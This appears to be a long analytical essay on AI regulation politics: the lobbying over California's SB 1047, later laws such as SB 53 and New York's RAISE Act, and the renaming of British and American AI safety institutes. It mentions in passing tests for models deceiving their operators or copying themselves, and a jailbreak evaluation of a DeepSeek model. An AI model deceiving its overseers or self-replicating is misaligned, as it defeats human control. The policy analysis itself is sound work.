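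In 2024 the bill's two main thresholds, 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, were close together. An Nvidia H100 chip working at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. The bill would apply if chips cost $2 an hour, for a total of $140 million, but not if they cost $1 an hour, for a total of $70 million. A state agency could revise the computing threshold from 2027, but the cost threshold could rise only with inflation. As chips became cheaper, the bill would have continued to exempt universities, nearly all start-ups and anyone else who spent less than the cost threshold on a single model, however capable the model was.

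The bill defined "critical harm" as one of the following, if a covered model caused it or materially enabled it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same scale of harm from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it
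- other harms of comparable severity.

Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

The bill required developers, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety and security protocol explaining how they would test for these dangers. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill protected employees who reported dangers to the state. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's attorney general could seek up to 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model just over the threshold, those maximums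 were about $10 million and $30 million.

### How companies, campaigners and politicians described it

Opponents most often said that the bill would hurt start-ups and open models. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, told Wiener that the bill would benefit "big tech" because big companies had "armies of lawyers" while start-ups would have to pay for outside counsel. The firm was making the capture claim as an investor in the companies that would supposedly suffer. It asserted that even young start-ups routinely spent over $100 million on training, but its evidence was that some had raised that much from investors, not that they had spent it on one model. It also counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but that was the threshold for fine-tuning, and the threshold for new models was 10²⁶. Its objection about fine-tuning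 was stronger, because the draft it was reading set no minimum cost for fine-tuning.

CalMatters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reported that Meta feared developers would stop releasing models openly if they were held responsible for everything other people did with them. People had downloaded Meta's open Llama models more than 300 million times. Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year if the bill became law. Newsom vetoed the bill, but Chinese open models still took the lead. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) made a similar case for open models, warning that AI was already consolidating in a few large companies. Mozilla had no frontier model to protect, but most of its income came from a search deal with Google, which also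 opposed the bill.

OpenAI (2024) argued that weapons of mass destruction were a matter of national security for the federal government to handle, and that a patchwork of state laws would weaken America's position against China. It said states could deal with deepfakes and bias in hiring, and it hardly mentioned start-ups. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". That is slightly unfair, since OpenAI did object to giving enforcement to the attorney general and a state board. But Congress had passed no law on catastrophic AI risk, so in practice OpenAI was asking for no binding rules on it for the time being. The federal bills it said it supported would have funded research, education and a testing institute.

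Some politicians used the distraction claim. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren complained that the bill addressed "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and job losses. Lofgren represented San Jose, in Silicon Valley, and was the committee's senior Democrat. The committee had authority over AI, and a state law would have bypassed it. Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California then asked Newsom to veto the bill. Chamber of Progress, a trade group, was blunter and wrote of "science fiction fantasies" in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* (2024).

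Supporters of the bill talked about mass casualties and ordinary legal responsibility. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth campaign group that co-sponsored the bill, told CalMatters that technology companies were frightened because "liability is alien to tech". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) called the duties "not onerous" and close to what developers already claimed to do. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety also sponsored the bill. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that sold AI safety tools and might have gained customers from compulsory audits. He gave up his shares after critics pointed this out. Elon Musk also supported the bill, in a post quoted in a news story on iSideWith.

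| Who | Interest | Main argument | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Would fall under the bill | National security and competition with China | Federal rules instead |
| Google | Would fall under the bill | California would become a bad place to develop AI | Opposed |
| Meta | Would fall under the bill; released its models openly | Harm to open models and small firms; no agreed safety tests | Opposed as drafted |
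| Anthropic, July | Would fall under the bill; already had a safety policy | Catastrophic misuse is near, but the rules are too rigid | Amend, then pass |
| Anthropic, August | The same | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Enforce with restraint if signed |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Investments in nearly 100 AI developers | Harm to start-ups and open models; China | Reconsider |
| Elon Musk | Owned xAI, a newer rival of OpenAI | AI is a potential risk to the public | Pass |
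| Sponsors | Campaign groups that depend on donors who share their concerns | Mass casualties; liability like other industries | Pass |
| Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | Reputations tied to their warnings | Severe risks from powerful models | Pass |
| Fei-Fei Li, Stanford | Co-founder of an AI start-up | Harm to open-source development | Opposed |
| House Democrats from California | Home-state industry; federal authority over AI | Speculative danger (Lofgren); harm to innovation | Shelve, later veto |

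### What the amendments removed

In July, in the first of two letters sent a month apart, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill as it stood. It objected to letting the state sue over an inadequate safety plan before any harm had occurred, and it thought a new state agency might be wrong about which precautions worked. It proposed instead that developers publish a safety plan but decide its contents themselves. The state would punish only failures to publish or follow the plan and false statements about it. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if a criminal had done the damage.

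In the letter, Anthropic argued for treating AI differently from other tools. Courts would not blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on one of its laptops, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent that. But a developer can train a model to refuse, so Anthropic thought developers should have a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them. The proposal would have exposed Anthropic itself to very large claims, but only if a disaster happened.

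Legislators accepted much of this in August. They dropped the planned Frontier Model Division, although a board and an existing agency kept some of its powers. They replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", a more familiar standard in American law. Company officers no longer had to certify their safety statements under penalty of perjury, which start-up founders had described as a threat to send developers to jail. The largest penalties now applied only if there was actual harm or an imminent threat. Legislators also added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which answered the better of Andreessen Horowitz's objections. However, they brought the start of audits forward from 2028 to 2026.

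One deletion helped large companies at the expense of small ones. The June draft required developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices and barred them from setting prices or terms of access in anticompetitive ways. Anthropic argued that these rules were irrelevant to safety and asked legislators to remove them, which they did.

On 21 August, the day OpenAI sent its letter of opposition, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though it was "not certain of this". Anthropic expected serious misuse of AI to become possible within one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. The two companies sold similar products in the same city and would have had the same duties under the bill, so commercial interest alone does not explain why Anthropic stressed catastrophe and OpenAI stressed national competitiveness. Anthropic's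 founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, which may partly explain the difference.

The amendments won over few other opponents. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, argued in a joint letter that the amendments could not fix a bill that regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) still complained of "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability", which is hard to reconcile with the bill's repeated use of reasonable care as the standard for developers.

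### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that the state had no role in regulating threats to national security. He objected mainly to the bill's thresholds. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do, and pointed to more than a dozen bills he had recently signed on specific, known risks.

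Newsom's reasons conflict with much of the lobbying against the bill. Start-ups had complained that the bill might cover them, but Newsom objected that it left out small models, and a law that met his objection would have burdened far more small companies. Senator Wiener made a similar point in a statement from his office, which said the veto message faulted the bill both for doing too little and for going too far.

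Newsom's later conduct also casts doubt on whether the thresholds were the deciding reason for his veto. A year later he signed a law that kept the limit of 10²⁶ operations and added an exemption for companies with lower revenue. That law dropped the audits, the ban on dangerous releases and most of the penalties, which suggests that the burden on developers mattered more. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so the state had a lot of tax revenue and jobs at stake.

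The message's wording shows a small trace of outside influence. It refers to the need to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", a phrase that also appears in Lofgren's letter of 7 August. The governor's staff may have taken it from Lofgren, or both offices may have used the same briefing. The shared phrase does not show that the letter determined the governor's decision.

Supporters and opponents of the bill each said the other side was helping the biggest companies. Mozilla had feared that the bill would entrench them, but the campaign group Accountable Tech called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The lobbying record fits Accountable Tech's claim better, since Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed the bill.

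### What state committees worry about

Newsom's preference for known risks is common among state governments. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) looked for official AI committees in all 50 states. They found 31, of which 18 had published reports. They gave each report separate scores, from zero to two, for how thoroughly it discussed AI's benefits and its risks in each of nine fields, such as health and education. Government services scored 30 out of a possible 36 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 and 17. No report mentioned any risk from AI in agriculture. Across all fields, the reports discussed benefits more thoroughly than risks, by a margin far too large to be chance.

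The team also compared the reports with 65 documents from a database of research on AI risks. Discrimination and misinformation came up about as often in both. But none of the reports discussed AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, which 48 per cent of the research documents mentioned. About one report in six mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57 per cent of the research documents.

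The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the database selects documents that classify AI risks, and such documents tend to list every risk. The reports also vary from five to 100 pages, and California's dates from 2023, before SB 1047. They are still useful evidence on the distraction and capture claims. Eleven of the 18 committees gave economic growth as one of their purposes, and industry was well represented among the people they heard. In New Jersey, 19 of 35 outside contributors came from companies and only three from civic groups. Yet Migineishvili and colleagues found that the committees treated AI as inevitable and full of promise, much as Leach found in the Senate hearings. If industry usually persuaded state officials by talking about catastrophe, some of that talk should have appeared in the reports.

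### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts for recommendations, which Wiener turned into a new bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes it as "much narrower than its predecessor". Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and report on each new model. They must also send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law does not set a level of safety that models must meet. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

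Legislators weakened SB 53 before it passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* analysis describes an earlier version that required annual audits from 2030. By September 2025 legislators had dropped the audits to satisfy opponents. They had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and raised the revenue at which the full duties begin from $100 million to $500 million. Smaller developers of frontier models still have to publish basic information about their models and report critical incidents. The Chamber of Progress opposed even this version, and three other business groups wanted further changes, although the committee warned that some positions might be out of date. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

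New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, that June. Assembly member Alex Bores, a former computer scientist, wrote it with Senator Andrew Gounardes, and their text was closer to SB 1047. New York governors can make signing a bill conditional on legislators agreeing to amend it, and Kathy Hochul used this power to bring the act close to California's new law. She signed it in December 2025, the legislature enacted the agreed changes in 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

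| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as agreed at signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full duties apply to | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | As in SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
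| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents and created an office within its financial regulator to oversee the law. But it dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the penalties by 90%.

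Companies accepted these laws much more readily than SB 1047. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 before the final vote, but repeated that it would prefer federal law. Meta called the signed law a positive step, and OpenAI welcomed it as a path towards harmonising with federal rules. OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the final version of New York's law. Acceptance was not universal, and a super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president later campaigned against Bores.

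### Which companies should have wanted SB 1047?

If large developers wanted safety rules as a barrier to rivals, we would expect OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to have led the campaign for SB 1047. All three had already published safety frameworks much like the bill's protocol, sold access to closed models, and could easily afford auditors. We would expect opposition from Meta, because it gave its models away, and from investors in start-ups.

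Meta and the investors behaved as predicted, but OpenAI and Google opposed the bill too. Anthropic, the company most likely to want a barrier to competitors, rejected the stricter version and gave the weaker one qualified approval. Musk, whose company xAI was barely a year old, supported the bill more clearly than any other AI company owner. He was suing OpenAI at the time and may have wanted to restrain it, but the bill would also have applied to xAI once it trained a large enough model.

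Stigler expected industries to seek control over entry, but SB 1047 would also have been a poor barrier to new companies. It would not have applied to them until they could spend $100 million on computing for one model, and a company with that much money can probably pay for an audit. The bill could more plausibly have harmed start-ups indirectly. If Meta had stopped releasing large models, start-ups would have had to rent closed ones from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and the state could have ordered those models to shut down. (In June 2026, customers of Claude Fable 5 suddenly lost access to it because of a government order.) But the way these three companies lobbied on the bill does not suggest that they were seeking those customers.

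A more careful version of the capture claim is that companies oppose liability but welcome disclosure rules that they already meet. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed expected something like this, and this version fits the later history much better. SB 53 resembles Anthropic's proposal of July 2024. Developers choose what goes into their plans, and the penalties mostly concern disclosure and honesty. As Anthropic had requested, the law gives developers 15 days to report most incidents and leaves out contractors. It omits the third element of Anthropic's proposal, liability for a developer whose poor plan contributes to a catastrophe.

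Anthropic warned in an August 2024 letter that under transparency rules alone, companies could announce very weak precautions and face only public disapproval. It endorsed SB 53 anyway. After the veto of SB 1047, it may have concluded that a weak law was the best available, or it may have been content with a law that required little of it. Its 2026 proposals for federal law went further, which gives some support to the first explanation.

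Anthropic also had a competitive reason to favor disclosure. It complained in 2024 that some companies had not adopted safety policies and that others were vague about theirs. A legal duty would make those competitors do work that Anthropic had already done, but they would have been other large developers, not newcomers. Legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold fivefold to meet the industry's objections, whereas companies that wanted to use the law against small rivals would have tried to keep the threshold low.

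Disclosure laws benefited the companies mainly by protecting them from stricter laws, which Moss and Carpenter would class as corrosive capture if improper influence produced that protection. The best evidence is from New York, where both houses had already passed a bill that banned dangerous releases and set penalties of up to $30 million. California's law gave Hochul a milder text to copy. It also gave companies a respectable reason to ask for that text, since they could argue for the same rules everywhere without talking about catastrophe.

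## Government AI institutes and the move from safety to security

California and New York can demand safety plans from AI developers, but neither has a laboratory to check them. Testing a frontier model takes specialists, computing power and sometimes classified knowledge, which national governments began to assemble in 2023. Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute that November, and by June 2025 both had removed "safety" from their institutes' names. Governments have reasons to prefer one description of AI's dangers over another, including economic growth, good relations with allies and an advantage over rivals.

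### From the Bletchley summit to two institutes

Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, put £100 million into a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023. UKAuthority's *UK Government plans to set up AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes the taskforce's initial focus as public services. Markson's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023) reported that only the safety research and testing moved across when the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that autumn. The science department remained responsible for finding uses for AI in government and strengthening British AI, so the people who tested models no longer had the job of promoting them.

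Sunak launched the institute at the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November. The summit focused on misuse of the most capable models and loss of control over them. In its introduction to the event, the UK government said that misinformation, bias and mass automation also mattered, but that other international bodies and national policies could deal with them better. Britain therefore began to separate bias from catastrophic risk 15 months before it renamed the institute.

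China signed the summit's general declaration, but the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list it among the ten countries that, with the European Union and ten companies, backed cooperation on testing. The practical work went to a group of friendly states, even though the summit was about dangers to all humanity.

The institute's own remit was wider than the summit's. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances, and listed four areas for testing:

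- abilities that help attackers, such as hacking and weapons design
- effects on society, including biased outputs, discrimination, manipulation and harm to democracy
- how well a model's safeguards hold up
- loss of control, for example through a model deceiving its operators or copying itself.

The AI Safety Institute would not certify any model as safe or decide whether a company could release it. Ministers justified the institute partly on security grounds from the start, arguing that only governments could test for some dangers because testing for them required very sensitive knowledge. By February 2024 it had about two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

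Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute in London during the week of the summit. It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. Its tasks included developing ways to authenticate AI-generated content and tests for known and new harms. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to models before release. Its staff and their British colleagues tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and the two institutes published the results that winter.

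### Paris, Munich and the British renaming

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates he had come to talk about opportunity, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about ...". He also raised the possibility of regulatory capture, saying that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. The question was fair, but Vance gave no example of a safety rule that favored incumbents, and in the same speech he told Europeans to stop tightening their regulation of American technology companies, which include the largest incumbents.

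European leaders had also changed their emphasis. Ursula von der Leyen, who had quoted the extinction statement in 2023, announced a plan at the summit to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration. According to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, the British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity".

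Three days after Vance spoke, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, used a security conference in Munich to rename the British body the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute would study weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would run a new criminal misuse team jointly with the Home Office, and work with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory and the national security agencies.

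Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. Ten days later, in a statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) described the listed dangers as priorities the team had always had and said other parts of the department were handling bias. This account fits the Bletchley summit but not the institute's founding paper, which had promised tests for biased outputs and systemic discrimination. Kyle still included loss of control among the risks, citing a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio when he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from the people misusing them. Computing therefore overstated the change when it said the institute would drop its focus on "the risks of AI".

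The new remit includes only some present harms, so the distinction between catastrophic risk and present harms does not fully explain what it covers. Fraud and child abuse images gained a dedicated team, while discrimination was dropped. The institute kept harms that involve a criminal or an attacker, and left cases such as a bank's software unfairly refusing loans to other bodies.

Kyle probably began planning the change before Vance's speech, since he could hardly have arranged a new team, several defence partnerships and an agreement with Anthropic in three days. His government had reason to expect the speech's message, because President Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. Britain also wanted investment. The agreement with Anthropic, announced in the same press release, concerned the use of AI in public services and science. A different unit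 negotiated it, but the government was now seeking a partnership with a company whose models its institute tested.

AI Now (2025), an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, criticised the change because it saw the defence partnership as a turn towards using frontier models in the armed forces. It also warned that weaknesses in the models could endanger national security. Muller (2025), in *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus*, was more concerned about who had supplied the ideas behind the change. Muller argues that British policymakers, surprised by ChatGPT, fitted AI into existing cybersecurity policy and relied heavily on the outlook of companies such as OpenAI. The comment offers little evidence of specific exchanges between officials and companies, so it suggests how companies may have influenced policy but does not show how much they did.

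### The American version

The United States changed the work of its AI institute before renaming it. In March 2025, *Wired* reported that new instructions to the institute's outside partners dropped references to AI safety and fairness and added a request for work on reducing "ideological bias". On 3 June, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

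Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He then gave the center's staff several national security tasks: testing for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", comparing American systems with those of adversaries, and checking the adversaries' systems for foreign influence and hidden malicious behaviour. They would also resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and promote American dominance of international standards.

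| Danger | UK, 2023 | UK, February 2025 | US, 2023–24 | US, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Biden's order | Not named |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No | Yes, through outside partners | Not named |
| Fraud and child abuse images | Partly | Yes, with a new team | Partly | Not named |
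| Foreign AI as a danger in itself | Not named | No, but tests cover all models | Not named | Yes |

The word "demonstrable", which Newsom had also used in his veto message, probably matters more than the change of name. Nobody can demonstrate a loss of control in advance the way a tester can demonstrate a break-in. The words "such as" left the center's staff room to consider other risks, but a cautious official could easily treat the list as complete. The instruction to look for covert behaviour applied to adversaries' systems, although an American model could also deceive its operators.

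Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, called the renaming a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group that wanted the institute to survive, which gave it a reason to stress continuity. Both were partly right, since the center kept its voluntary agreements with developers and continued to test for dangerous abilities, but its international job changed from building common tests with allies to defending American companies against foreign rules.

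Neither renaming was securitisation by the strict definition. Kyle and Lutnick both used the language of security, and Lutnick named adversaries, but they asked for research, voluntary agreements and technical standards, none of which requires exceptional powers. The June 2026 order that made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 comes much closer, because the government imposed it at once and did not explain its concern in detail.

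### Two institutes by December 2026

The British institute grew under its new name and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's government broke up the science department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*). In October HM Treasury promised it an additional £120 million, more than the taskforce had received in 2023, though the announcement gave no time period for the money (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

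The rest of that package shows what the government considered urgent. It included £165 million for defence against biological threats, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and £60 million for national cyber defences. Research on how AI would change jobs received £10 million a year. OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million in credits for using their models at a new biosecurity laboratory. The credits cost the companies less than their face value, as with Anthropic's Glasswing credits, but a government that accepts such help has one more reason to stay on good terms with the firms its institute tests.

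The AI Security Institute's published work covers more than security. Besides the cyber tests described earlier, it published a study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people, a subject from the old list of effects on society. It also found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Its official mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", and does not mention adversaries.

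The American center's record is worse. Its best-known publication after the renaming, from autumn 2025, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. Lutnick presented the findings as proof of American dominance. The difference in safeguards may well be real, but the government was using a safety test to promote American products, much as critics accuse companies of using warnings to promote their own.

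Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put the center into law and authorize its funding. A month later, the center's director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months in the job, and the head of NIST took over temporarily, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). By November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) was describing a tiny office that still had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House.

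The British and American governments changed their vocabulary in similar ways within four months of each other, with nearly opposite results. Both bodies moved closer to political power. This brought the British institute money, and it continued to publish. In the United States, it led the center to stop publishing research and raised doubts about its independence. The word "security" cannot explain both outcomes. The British institute's larger staff and established habit of publishing probably helped protect it.

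### Delhi and the end of the safety summits

India hosted the next summit in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. Its themes were people, planet and progress, and one of its seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI. The Bletchley summit had focused much more on catastrophic risk.

India had an interest in this change, just as Britain had in the original framing. Sunak wanted Britain to lead a new field of safety research, while India wanted investment and cheaper access to computing power for developing countries. The Indian agenda also addressed a reasonable complaint that a few rich countries had been deciding which of AI's effects deserved a summit. The international network of safety institutes had also dropped the word "safety" in December 2025 and now described its work as measurement, evaluation and science, so security was not the only replacement for safety.

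### What the American documents contain

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 "speech acts" (reports, orders, statements and articles by people with authority) to find out how American institutions describe AI as a security issue. They chose texts from government, technical organisations and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. They started with a list of codes, or labels for themes, added more after a first reading, and finished with 30.

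Security was the most frequent code, with 1,367 passages, followed by risk (1,135), control (659), militarisation (575), regulation (457), protection (388), threat (383), impact (293) and adversary (255). The overlaps between codes are more informative than these totals. Regulation appeared with risk 66 times but with adversary only once, while militarisation appeared with adversary 18 times.

This pattern supports the study's main finding, that the US government uses threat logic and risk logic side by side. In Biden's 2023 executive order, regulation made up 20.32 per cent of all codes and militarisation 1.60 per cent. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, regulation made up 3.34 per cent and militarisation 10.67 per cent, and the study counted 696 references to China. Two of the 25 texts, including a 2024 speech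 by the secretary of state about AI and sustainable development, contained no security logic.

Most of the technical organisations leaned towards macrosecuritisation, which treats humanity as the thing to protect. Three statements by an international group of scientists, drafted in Oxford, Beijing and Venice, combined warnings of catastrophic danger with calls for ordinary, long-term governance. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 as threat logic, because it named a threat to survival and compared AI to nuclear war. An exception was a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, which presented the United States as the defender of the free world against China. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also note that he founded an AI investment firm.

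They suggest that an institution's mandate largely determines which logic it uses. That is plausible, but a national security commission exists to discuss adversaries, so its vocabulary may reflect little more than its assigned task. They also noticed that threat logic was more common in documents from Trump's first term than from Biden's, though they had too few documents to be sure. Lutnick's statement, which came after the period they studied, fits this pattern.

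A few documents may dominate the counts, because a long report contributes far more passages than a one-sentence statement. The article describes no check of whether a second reader would have assigned the same codes. The Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded the research and employs both authors, has a stake in how governments treat such risks. It wants long-term policy on them, and the study's preference for risk logic suits that aim.

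### What "safety" means in three jurisdictions

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, asked whether governments that use the same words mean the same thing. They collected official texts from the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, Biden's order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program moved through each collection in windows of 15 words and recorded which terms appeared together. To measure how closely two terms *x* and *y* were associated, Guo and Zhang used normalised pointwise mutual information:

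NPMI(*x*, *y*) = log[*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*) × *P*(*y*))] / −log *P*(*x*, *y*)

Here *P*(*x*) is the share of windows that contain *x*, and *P*(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both *x* and *y*. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and a score of 1 means they only appear together.

| | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term linked to the most other terms | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* (safety or security) |
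| Closest companions of "safety" | Health (0.517), security (0.319) | Robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | Stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226) |
| Most influential term in the network | Conformity assessment | Education | Generated content |

Guo and Zhang conclude that each government regulates AI as a different kind of thing. The EU certifies it as a product that should not injure people or violate their rights, the United States manages it as an engineering system whose failures differ from sector to sector, and China stabilises it as a service that could disturb social order. They call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that it obstructs international agreement even when everyone wants one.

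The European result is convincing because "health" appears 83 times in the EU texts, and most of the windows that contain it also contain "safety", as one would expect of a law built on product safety. The American result is much weaker. A word that occurs once falls within 15 successive windows, and "robustness" and "reliability" each fall within exactly 15, so each seems to occur only once in the American texts, close to "safety". NPMI gives high scores to rare words like these, so the claim that Americans understand safety as technical performance is based partly on two words. By the same calculation, "stability" occurs about nine times in the Chinese texts.

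The Chinese findings do match what is known of the country's rules. *Anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese official could not replace one word with the other, as Kyle did in Munich. Since 2023, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules serve the Communist Party's interest in controlling information, and they could also help officials find a dangerous model. A national framework published in 2024 and revised in 2025 also covers loss of control. China presents its Global AI Governance Initiative as serving humanity, but the initiative also includes opposition to technological monopolies and to efforts to keep other countries from developing AI, which suits a government facing American export controls.

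*How national narratives drive AI policy* (Yang et al., 2026) likewise concludes that conflicting national narratives obstruct cooperation. Guo and Zhang go further and say their findings invalidate explanations based on rivalry. But two governments can regulate different aspects of AI at home and still compete for the same chips and engineers. Governments can also cooperate on a shared object, as the British and American institutes did when they tested the same two models in 2024. The EU's code of practice also singles out dangers close to those on the British list. Because Trump revoked the Biden order, part of the American collection no longer described American policy when the study appeared.

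Neither study can establish motive. An official who sincerely fears Chinese AI and one who wants a larger budget may write the same paragraph, and a program or human coder will count it the same way. Coding can show that a framing changed, which institutions use it and whether it varies with their mandates. According to an analysis published by the British International Studies Association (BISA), material interests alone do not account for the competition between the United States, China and the EU. Governments also choose which official texts to publish. If an agency begins to treat AI as secret, researchers will have fewer documents to count when the change is greatest.

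### The NSA's request

Supporters of the security framing can point to gains. A minister who would ignore a seminar on AI safety will make time for a briefing about attacks on the power grid. In November 2026 the British institute's two directors wrote directly to the prime minister, and Downing Street published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Agencies with secret knowledge of weapons can also help build tests that no company could design alone. The effect on funding is less certain, because Sunak had found £100 million before the institute changed its name.

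The move to security has two drawbacks, secrecy and a narrower agenda. A body that concentrates on spies, criminals and terrorists may overlook harm from a model that nobody is misusing. Britain has so far partly avoided this by keeping loss of control on its list of risks. Secrecy is a problem at the American center, where outsiders cannot check tests that it no longer publishes.

In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported a case that showed these benefits and drawbacks unusually clearly. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, private messages and state secrets. The National Security Agency (NSA) then asked both companies to pause such research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

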